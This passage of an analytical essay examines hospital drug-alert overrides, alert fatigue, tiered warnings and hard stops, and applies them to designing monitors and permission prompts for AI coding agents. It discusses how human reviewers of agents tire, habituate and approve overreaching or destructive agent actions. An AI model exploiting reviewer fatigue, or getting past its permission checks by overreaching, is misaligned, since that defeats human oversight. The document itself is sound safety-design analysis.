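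Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate tend to lead to harm more often. Poly and colleagues report that in the intensive-care study, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. The figures were 30.8 and 0 for kidney alerts, and 11.5 and 0.6 for allergy alerts. A study of dose alerts alone found a smaller gap, 5.0 versus 1.3.

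This is strong evidence against the first premise. Doctors in those intensive care units overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, mostly with good reason, but a small group of the overridden alerts were about patients in real danger.

Reviewers counted 56 events and were certain that the drug was the cause in only four. Most of the rest were abnormal heart tracings, which can precede a dangerous rhythm but may occur without symptoms. In the most serious case, a patient had a cardiac arrest after an override that may have contributed to it, and died a few days later.

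The comparison also doesn't show how many adverse events the doctors would have prevented by heeding the alerts. Reviewers call an override inappropriate partly because the patient was at high risk, and high-risk patients have more adverse events however their doctors respond to alerts. Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer, but some of that difference may be due to how ill they already were. The study does show that reviewers could identify the dangerous overrides, which counting overrides would not do.

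Appropriate overrides far outnumbered inappropriate ones, so at these rates about three quarters of the 56 events must have followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate. Intensive care often involves accepting a known risk because the alternatives are worse.

Total harm can also be small. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) began with more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and identified seven adverse drug events, which were again more likely when the doctor had overridden in error. Defenders of adaptive monitors can fairly cite that number, but the study was retrospective, so it could include only harm that staff had recorded. Few other studies have looked for harm; of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues included, five assessed what happened to patients.

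### Telling judgement from reflex

An override rate can't separate a considered decision from a reflex, and the reasons that many hospitals ask doctors to give may not do so reliably either. In the primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied, doctors who overrode a serious interaction alert had to choose a reason from a short list, and the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". The researchers then checked the patients' charts. Of the 121 overrides with this reason that had passed a first screening as appropriate, they found the monitoring in 43 (35.5%). Doctors who said they would adjust the dose followed through more often, in 21 of 35 cases.

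In another 80 responses, doctors gave the reason as "other" and left the explanation blank. The charts contained a plausible reason for 70 of these overrides, often that the patient had taken both drugs before, although a monitor would naturally treat them as the least thoughtful. The blank answers were therefore better supported than the promises to monitor. "Will monitor" is still not a reliable sign of monitoring, even though some patients may have had blood tests outside the hospital network, where the researchers couldn't see them, and the sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

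Some stated reasons for overrides are false. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The prescriber overrode the alert, saying that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and the patient developed a rash.

The menus of override reasons are also part of the problem. *Structured override reasons for drug–drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and Aaron, 2019) reports 177 different override reasons across ten sites, many of them irrelevant to drug interactions.

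Response time is harder to fake. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,152 doctors in Singapore from the day their hospital introduced a new alert. The alert warned that a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time might get an infection, and asked the doctor to order its removal or give a reason for keeping it. Doctors could also dismiss the alert, but it came back the next time they opened the patient's record. They dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of them in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is too fast to have read the text. Their average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time they saw the alert to 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth.

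To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score *H* that starts at zero and changes after every alert:

new *H* = old *H* + α × (*a* − old *H*)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.65, and one proper response then lowers it only to 0.59. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the current alert. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

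However, speed alone doesn't prove a lack of thought. On average, a doctor saw this alert about eight times for the same patient, and someone who decided on Monday to leave the catheter in doesn't need to think it through again on Tuesday. The score is built from past dismissals, so it could partly reflect such settled decisions, although Wang and colleagues adjusted for how often each doctor had seen the alert. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* considered mental shortcuts an efficient way to handle alerts and often didn't feel fatigued when using them, but they could still misread an unusual alert that resembled a familiar one.

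Response time is therefore most useful for discarding evidence. A monitor shouldn't treat a one-second dismissal as an opinion about the warning, and Wang and colleagues advise researchers who use dismissal rates to measure relevance to account for speed. A slow response proves little, since the doctor may have been answering the phone. The same caution applies to people who supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among them, and a filter trained on their clicks would learn their habits as well as their judgement.

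Independent review is the best of the three methods, but its standard varies between studies. Reviewers within a study usually agree. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement ran from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But each research team wrote its own criteria, so high agreement may only mean that the reviewers applied those criteria consistently. Park and colleagues found much weaker agreement, 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded properly.

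The share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of their 496 overrides appropriate when they first screened them. The figure drops to 43% if an override counts as appropriate only when the chart also supports the stated reason or shows the promised follow-up. Anyone comparing two appropriateness rates needs to know whether the reviewers accepted promised follow-up without evidence that it happened.

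Review is also slow. Slight and colleagues examined 3.3% of nearly 15,000 overrides, and a monitor for coding agents could produce that many approvals in a day. But reviewing a few hundred from each type of warning, drawn at random, would be enough to distinguish type A from type B.

### Why a high override rate is still worth acting on

The override rate is still useful. Under the equation, it can reach 95% only if nearly all the warnings are false alarms, people are overriding most of the true ones, or there is some mixture of the two. Something is wrong unless people are overriding true warnings and then dealing with the danger in another way, as with the digoxin test. A rate that high is a good reason to inspect a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict what the inspection will find.

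Inspecting overrides can take little work because a few causes often produce most of them. Eight drugs accounted for about three quarters of the alerts that Slight and colleagues sampled. In the study of very severe interactions, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of all alerts. The software searched too wide a span of time for overlapping drugs and ignored facts about the individual patient, such as ECG results. A hospital that found these faults could correct the rule and keep the alert for patients who were at risk.

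Sometimes the problem is how an alert fits into the work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts and arrange an assessment. Diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list triggered it, regardless of why the patient had been admitted, and nurses couldn't take action from within the alert. Software that learned from overrides might drop such an alert, while a person who read it would be more likely to change the trigger and add a button for ordering the assessment.

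Sometimes the inspection should start with the people who override the most alerts. In the study of outpatient kidney alerts, 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while prescribers who received 20 or fewer overrode 70%. Slight and colleagues suggest contacting prescribers who often override alerts inappropriately and working with them on their prescribing. An adaptive monitor that pooled everyone's responses would instead let the people who receive the most alerts decide what everyone else sees.

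A hospital shouldn't make a lower override rate its goal. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cautions that reducing override rates might not reduce inappropriate overrides, since many overrides draw on clinical knowledge that the software lacks. Suppressing warnings can even make the statistics look better while patients do worse. If a hospital stopped showing type B warnings, its records would no longer contain any overrides of them, but 300 dangers per thousand would go ahead instead of 273.

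## Whether fewer warnings restore attention

The second premise in the case for adapting is that people read the remaining warnings more carefully once some are removed. Whether they do depends on why they stopped reading them.

### Overload, lost trust and habit

People may be overloaded, with more warnings than they have the time or concentration to read. In that case, removing any warnings should help, even correct ones. The benefit should come quickly and apply to every kind of warning that remains, because they all compete for the same attention.

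People may instead have lost trust because so many earlier warnings were wrong. In that case, the share of warnings that are correct matters more than the number of warnings. Suppose 5% of a hospital's alerts are about real dangers. If the hospital drops half of its alerts at random, the share is still 5%, and doctors have no new reason to read them. If it drops half of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, the share rises to 9.5%. But doctors won't respond to the improvement until they notice it, which could take months. Doctors who judge each type of alert separately would trust only the type that improved.

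People may also stop taking in a message simply because they have seen it hundreds of times, even if it is usually right. Removing other warnings would then do little, but changing how the message looks might help.

Researchers often combine these causes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) attributes alert fatigue to high volume, low specificity or poor fit with the work. But the causes can occur separately. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. Reducing the number of alerts would not obviously restore that clinician's attention to them.

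### What predicts whether clinicians respond

Ancker and colleagues tested some of these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The reminders suggested care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening, and the typical clinician accepted 19% of them. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had almost no room to fall.

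Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who had more patients or visits in a year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues, but yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared.

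The 30% figure may be weaker evidence of overload than it seems. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders per visit accepts 0.60 on average. If a fourth reminder lowers the rate by 30%, to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit. That is nearly as many as before, perhaps because a visit has time for only so many vaccines and tests. Removing the fourth reminder would then restore the acceptance rate without improving care much.

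Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which counts against the idea that drug alerts and reminders draw on a single pool of attention. However, Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects patients with complex conditions who take many medicines.

The result for repeats has more than one possible explanation. Dismissing a repeat takes effort, which adds to overload, and a repeat is also likely to be uninformative, which erodes trust. The clinician may also have already decided. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder for that patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Whatever the reason, repeats are promising candidates for removal, because the clinician's earlier override was at least a response about the same patient.

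To test whether repetition alone makes people less responsive, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, which recommended flu vaccines for patients over 65. Many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out an effect of repetition, especially since Wang and colleagues found that doctors in Singapore dismissed a repeated alert faster and faster.

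### Two hospitals that hid their milder alerts

Comparisons between clinicians can't show what happens when a hospital removes alerts. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, hid interaction alerts rated "intermediate" and kept showing those rated "severe". The hospital hoped doctors would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and, secondarily, more alerts of other kinds.

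*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off at least one alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Because one pop-up could list several alerts, the researchers also looked separately at orders with a single alert, where they could tell which alert the doctor had responded to:

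| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but doctors may not have become more attentive. The earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts, which doctors probably already accepted more often. The hospital's data did not separate the two levels before the change. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and severe alerts made up the same 4,461 of the original 19,217, the overall rate would have been the observed 2.1%. The change in the mix of alerts could therefore explain the entire rise.

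Suppose instead that doctors had accepted both kinds at the same 2.1%, which is more favourable to the hospital's decision. In that case, the change led them to accept about 83 additional severe alerts but hid about 306 intermediate alerts they would have accepted. That is worthwhile only if heeding a severe alert prevents nearly four times as much harm as heeding an intermediate one. It may well, but the researchers didn't measure harm to patients. They also couldn't tell whether doctors who erased an order later placed it again, as many did in Seoul.

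The duplicate and allergy alerts are a fairer test of attention because the hospital didn't change the rules for showing them. If overload had been making doctors ignore alerts, they should have accepted more of these too after the cut, but they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. The cut may have been too small to relieve the overload, since about one order in six still set off an alert. Many duplicate alerts were also useless however carefully doctors read them, because the software had no exception for drugs that patients commonly need more than once a day.

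Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston allows a better comparison. By 1 March 2016, its outpatient clinics had used new prescribing software for nine months, and the software interrupted doctors for all three tiers of drug interaction alert. That day the hospital hid the lowest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Over the next six months, doctors accepted 12.7% of top-tier alerts, up from 9.1% in the six months before the change. Acceptance of middle-tier alerts rose from 6.9% to 9.2%.

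The greater severity of the remaining alerts might explain the rise at Bayview, but it can't explain the rise at Brigham, where the figures compare each tier with itself. The Brigham result is therefore the best evidence here that fewer warnings make people more responsive. Defenders can fairly call the 40% relative increase in acceptance large, because alerts of all kinds fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. But of every 1,000 of the most serious interaction alerts, doctors accepted just 36 more than before and still overrode 873.

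Some of that gain may have come from how the Brigham program displayed alerts. It showed them together when the doctor signed a batch of orders, and one click could override them all. With fewer minor alerts in the batch, a serious one was probably easier to spot. A coding agent that shows one prompt at a time would not get this benefit. The hospital had no comparison group, so the increase might also partly reflect doctors getting used to the new software.

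Earlier evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* cites two hospitals that cut alerts and saw no change in the share that doctors accepted. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. That fall may not reflect renewed attention, because removing alerts that pharmacists always override lowers the rate even if their behaviour stays the same. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%.

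Hospitals don't always measure attention after cutting alerts. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese university hospital that removed about 13,000 interruptions a month. In a survey beforehand, 55% of the doctors who answered said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. The researchers then tracked what doctors prescribed, but not whether they read the remaining alerts more carefully. One of the removed alerts had warned doctors that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions of seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after its removal, so the alert may have had a small effect even though it was among the least popular in the survey.

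### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation, which found that fewer warnings can be safer, relies on a formula for how a reviewer tires:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Here *r* is the reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action. The load is the number of actions the reviewer has been sent so far, and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. When *C* is 25, reliability is 0.70 at the 40th review and 0.20 from the 65th onwards.

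Each harmless action sent to this reviewer therefore makes them less reliable on later actions. If the guard approves the harmless action instead, the reviewer will be fresher when they reach dangerous actions further back in the queue. But the guard will sometimes approve a dangerous action by mistake.

Under this formula, showing fewer warnings is safer only when the guard can already identify which ones matter. Suppose dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. A reviewer who sees all 125 of Turan's test actions has an average reliability of 48%, compared with 65% for one who sees only 80. Sending 80 is therefore better only if those 80 include at least three quarters of the dangerous actions. A guard that picked 80 at random would include 64% of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer would catch fewer of them than by checking all 125.

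Turan repeated the simulation for reviewers with different capacities:

| Capacity *C* | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 while still sending every action for review lets 39% of the danger through, slightly less than the 42% that gets through when the original reviewer is sent the optimal share of actions. Adding a second reviewer helps even more, since by the same formula two reviewers who split the 125 actions evenly would each be about 77% reliable on average. The simulation supports hiring another reviewer at least as well as it supports suppressing warnings, although a second reviewer costs more.

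About two thirds of Turan's test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use. When dangerous actions are rarer, it matters more which actions are sent to the reviewer. In the earlier illustration, ten of every 1,000 actions are dangerous. Turan's reviewer would catch about two of the ten if they saw all 1,000 actions, about five if they saw only what Anthropic's fast first filter flags, and eight if they saw only what remains after both stages. The gain is large, but it comes from a more accurate classifier, and neither stage needs a record of past human overrides.

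These numbers all depend on an assumed curve, and Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's Claude Code testers had a catch rate of only about 17% even early in a session, and it fell to 5% after fifty prompts.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They trained a system to decide which images to classify itself and which to send to a human expert. The simulated expert's accuracy rises over the first few cases and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. The system did better than ones that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant, but Zhang and colleagues based the curve on earlier psychology research and didn't measure it in their own experts. Turan's paper and theirs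 are therefore not independent evidence that reviewers tire this way.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no such decline among 360 specialists in England who read mammograms from more than a million women. Their cancer detection rate stayed the same over 200 women's mammograms in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. Under Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss four in five dangers from the sixty-fifth case on. The specialists also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and called back fewer women for further tests, down from 4.7% to 3.2%.

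Staying attentive is probably easier when reading mammograms than when approving an agent's commands. Looking for cancer is the specialists' main task, while a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else. The specialists also chose when to take breaks. Still, the study shows that a long run of mostly harmless cases needn't make people miss the dangerous ones, and that working faster isn't always careless. A company that wants to use a fatigue curve to set its monitor should measure one on its own reviewers.

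### How much attention a monitor can count on

A much larger cut in warnings might help more than the hospital results suggest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that agents can produce hundreds of prompts per session. Under Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, a reviewer who answers 300 prompts has an average reliability of 32%. Halving the prompts raises this to only 44%, but cutting them to 30 raises it to 99%. If real reviewers behave similarly, Bayview and the Brigham may have removed too few alerts to see much benefit. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but neither hospital tested it. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since the group that answered fewer prompts approved more of the overreach.

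People who supervise agents may also approve more over time because they come to trust the agent, and showing fewer warnings would not change that. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes to public projects. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

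Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the reviewers approved more because the code improved, there may have been no lost attention to restore.

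Planners can reasonably use the Brigham's 3.6 percentage points as an upper estimate of how much a moderate cut in warnings raises the share of the remaining ones that people heed. Bayview's figures are consistent with no gain, and they are no reason to expect a benefit for other types of warning.

Suppose a monitor suppresses 1,000 warnings and keeps 1,000, of which 50 are about real dangers. If people then heed warnings 3.6 percentage points more often, whether the danger is real or not, they stop 1.8 more dangers. If they had been heeding half of the suppressed warnings about real dangers, and all dangers are equally harmful, the cut prevents more harm than it allows only if fewer than four of the suppressed warnings were about real dangers. That is about one in 280, compared with one in 20 among the warnings that remain.

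The gain could be much larger if the extra attention goes mainly to the dangerous cases. Anywhere from none to all of the 36 additional acceptances per 1,000 could involve real dangers, and neither hospital reviewed patients' charts to find out. Until someone does, a monitor's designers should suppress a warning only if they would accept losing it even without any gain in attention. They can still count the time people save, since that is certain.

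## Ranking warnings by severity, and hard stops

Hospitals can also keep every warning and vary how hard each one is to ignore. Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, began doing this in 2001. Its earlier software interrupted doctors for every drug interaction it found and let them override any warning by typing a reason. The new version used the same list of interactions but sorted them into three tiers.

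### Three tiers

A top-tier warning is a hard stop. If a doctor prescribes sildenafil (Viagra) to a patient who takes a nitrate for heart disease, the button for continuing the order doesn't work until the doctor agrees to stop the nitrate. A middle-tier warning also interrupts, but the doctor can go ahead after choosing a reason from a list or typing one. A bottom-tier warning is a passive notice on the prescribing screen and needs no keystrokes.

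Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, counted a year of these warnings in 31 primary care practices:

| Tier | What the doctor must do | Warnings in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Give up one of the two drugs | 73 (0.4%) |
| Middle | Give up one drug or supply a reason | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| Bottom | Nothing | 12,760 (76.9%) |

About three quarters of the warnings therefore did not interrupt anyone, though they all stayed on the screen. The 1,510 clinicians who received warnings averaged about two and a half interruptions each over the year. They accepted 46% of the middle-tier warnings, a far higher rate than at most hospitals.

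Paterno did not measure whether doctors acted on the passive notices, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. Bell, Khimji and colleagues reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025). Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in eight of twelve randomised trials. All four studies of purely passive alerts also reported an improvement, but none was randomised. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009) cites a study in which passive reminders to order laboratory tests made no difference. Moving a warning to the bottom tier may therefore lose nearly as much protection as suppressing it.

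The design also depends on ranking the dangers correctly, and experts disagree about the rankings. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One database rated 343 interactions as major, 44.8% of those it found. Another found more interactions but rated only 64 (5.5%) as major. A hospital that made every major interaction a hard stop would block its doctors five times as often with the first database as with the second.

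### Evidence that tiers change what doctors do

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two teaching hospitals over the year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one displayed them in tiers by severity. According to Paterno's earlier plan for the comparison, that hospital was Massachusetts General. The other, Brigham and Women's, still showed every interaction in the same way on its inpatient wards. Together, the hospitals produced 71,350 alerts.

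| Severity of the interaction | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The software gave doctors no other way to continue, so the 100% acceptance rate is no evidence that the warnings persuaded anyone. The hard stop also affected few orders. According to Patient Safety Solutions, 0.2% of the alerts at the tiered hospital were in the top tier. That is about 60 alerts in the year. If doctors there would otherwise have accepted 34% of them, the hard stop changed about 40 orders.

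The middle tier is more informative, because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts, and doctors at the tiered hospital overrode them less often. The tiers might have reduced overrides by showing doctors that an interruption was serious. But doctors there also got fewer interruptions, and *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide by one of Paterno's co-authors, gives reduced alert fatigue as the likely reason for the difference. The staff and patients differed too, and a large number of alerts can't make up for having only two hospitals to compare.

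Newer figures come from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where software checks outpatient and emergency prescriptions for problems such as a wrong dose. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.0% of flagged prescriptions were never issued when the doctor only saw a reminder, 54.2% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 96.9% when revision was mandatory.

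The three levels covered different mistakes, so the strength of the warning doesn't fully explain the difference in responses. Across all levels, the hospital stopped 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged as wrong for the patient's condition. Correcting a dose is easier than abandoning a treatment. Warnings about the dose of a single nasal spray, mostly for children, produced 15,113 of the 40,877 successful interceptions. Still, the 1% response to reminders is a reason to doubt that people read passive notices.

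### What happened when the Brigham lost its tiers

The Brigham's outpatient clinics had used the tiered system for years when the hospital switched to commercial software on 31 May 2015. The new program interrupted doctors for interactions in all three tiers, which now differed only in colour, icon and label, and let them override any alert without giving a reason. Over the next six months, doctors accepted 8.4% of top-tier alerts, down from 100%, and 7.5% of middle-tier alerts, down from 29.3%.

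The end of the hard stop explains why top-tier acceptance could fall at all. The new software also came with a much larger database of interactions, which probably included more trivial ones. But acceptance fell for identical pairs of drugs as well:

| Drug pair | Old tier | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin (antibiotic) and tizanidine (muscle relaxant) | Top | 100% | 21.6% |
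| Clarithromycin (antibiotic) and simvastatin (for cholesterol) | Top | 100% | 18.0% |
| Citalopram (antidepressant) and omeprazole (for stomach acid) | Middle | 29.6% | 8.9% |
| Amlodipine (for blood pressure) and simvastatin | Middle | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin (blood thinner) | Middle | 31.7% | 17.9% |

One obvious possible cause is alert volume. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and medication alerts of all kinds from 9 to 36. But when the hospital hid the lowest tier in March 2016, middle-tier acceptance regained only 2.3 of the roughly 22 percentage points it had lost. This only partly tests the explanation, because doctors still received almost three times as many interruptive interaction alerts as under the old system. Trust may also take longer than six months to return.

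The new software also warned doctors later, when they signed the order rather than as soon as they picked a drug. By then they had filled in the details, so changing their minds would waste more work. The old software had required an answer to each alert, but the new one let doctors dismiss a whole batch with one click.

Finally, an interruption was no longer much of a sign that the hospital considered the interaction serious, as it had been under the old system. The middle-tier result that Paterno and colleagues found fits both this explanation and the volume explanation.

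Doctors also no longer had to give a reason for overriding an alert, though this probably mattered least. Wright and colleagues collected data from ten American sites, where doctors overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts. Two of the sites required a reason for every override, and their rates were 93% and 90%.

Because everything changed on the same day, nobody can tell how much timing, batching and the lost difference between tiers each contributed to the problem. Designers of other systems could fix all three without removing any warnings.

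*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined how doctors responded to drug interaction alerts that had been hard stops but that they could now override. In the year from April 2016, doctors at an academic health centre with newly installed software overrode 193 of these alerts, or 87.3%. Reviewers considered only one of those overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode 95.8% of other high-priority interaction alerts, and reviewers considered 68.7% of the overrides they sampled appropriate.

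A monitor that suppressed any warning with an override rate above 85% would drop both groups, including the one where the doctors were almost always wrong. The figure of one in 193 partly reflects the rules for judging, because the former hard stops covered combinations that experts thought doctors should never prescribe, which left reviewers little room to excuse an override. Data on harm provide some independent support. Among the reviewed overrides after which the patient received the drugs, adverse drug events followed 9.4% of the inappropriate ones and 4.3% of the appropriate ones. In a quarter of the reviewed cases, the patient never received the drugs, so something after the override, such as a pharmacist's check or a change of mind, also prevented some of the danger.

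### When a hard stop delays treatment

The best evidence against hard stops comes from a randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, explain how they and their colleagues ran it. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the hospitals already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept prescribing both.

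The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly doctors in training, to that existing practice or to a near-hard stop. Clinicians in the second group saw a message that the computer couldn't process the order and that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did only seven times.

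The researchers counted a block as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57.2% of the 194 blocks succeeded. In the other group, the computer silently recorded 148 occasions when the block would have appeared, and the success rate was 13.5%. After adjustment, the block reduced the odds of a reorder by 88%. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but it still made a difference at the end.

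The researchers also checked every month for harm caused by the block and found four cases among the 52 patients whose orders had triggered it. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, never received the antibiotic meant to prevent infection. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of the four seems to have developed an infection or a blood clot as a result. Even so, the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months, Penn Medicine reports. The board had at first questioned whether denying the block to half of the clinicians was ethical.

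The trial shows that a hard stop is dangerous when some patients need the action it blocks. It doesn't establish that the block did more harm than good, because the researchers didn't count how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends reserving hard stops for situations such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

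Hokkaido University Hospital blocks orders for forbidden drug pairs, but doctors can override a block by phoning a pharmacist for a password that changes daily and entering it with a reason. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* covers a year in which doctors faced 170 such blocks, not counting repeats. They cancelled 59 of the orders and used a password for the other 111. The researchers found no resulting harm in those patients' records, but 111 cases are too few to rule out a harm rate of up to about 2.7%.

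The hospital's log contained 1,449 alerts, more than eight for every block the researchers counted. Some alerts were repeated because patients came back for the same drugs, and others because doctors who didn't understand the system kept trying to click past the message, apparently unaware that they could appeal.

An override that requires a doctor to phone for a password is much better evidence than an ordinary click, because the doctor must at least know about the danger. Thirty-five of the 111 overrides involved the same two types of cholesterol drug, which is a good reason for the hospital to ask whether this pair still needs a block. A hospital could therefore strengthen a doubtful warning for a few months to learn whether doctors reject it on purpose or by habit.

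### Four ways to escalate a warning about an AI agent

If a coding agent's request to delete a database appears in the same box as its request to run the tests, and the same keys approve both, the developer may well treat them alike. A monitor could show the dangerous request separately and make the developer type the database's name to approve it. It could also raise the issue when the agent presents its plan, before hours of work depend on the deletion. The Brigham's experience suggests that timing and appearance matter, but the hospital didn't test either alone.

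Requiring a reason for each override looks like the weakest option. Wright and colleagues cite studies in which people typed a space or random characters to get past the question, and at Hokkaido nearly all the reasons were "others". Paterno noticed that clinicians had overridden a warning about a painkiller and a muscle relaxant 27 times with the reason "Will adjust dose as recommended". When she reproduced the warning, it did not recommend a dose.

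A better approach is to let people carry out the precaution from within the warning. Wright and colleagues suggest that an alert about heart rhythm should include a button for ordering an ECG. Similarly, a monitor could offer to back up a database before it is deleted, so the developer doesn't have to promise to do it later.

In Shanghai, when a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a middle-level warning, the software sent the prescription to a pharmacist if one was online. Pharmacists objected to 220 of the 1,089 prescriptions they decided on, and doctors accepted 160 of those objections. Tang and colleagues also report 295 cases in which no pharmacist answered within 30 seconds, so the software let the prescription through. Under that rule, the system approves more prescriptions as reviewers get busier. A monitor for AI agents should refuse or wait when nobody answers, at least if the action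 is hard to undo.

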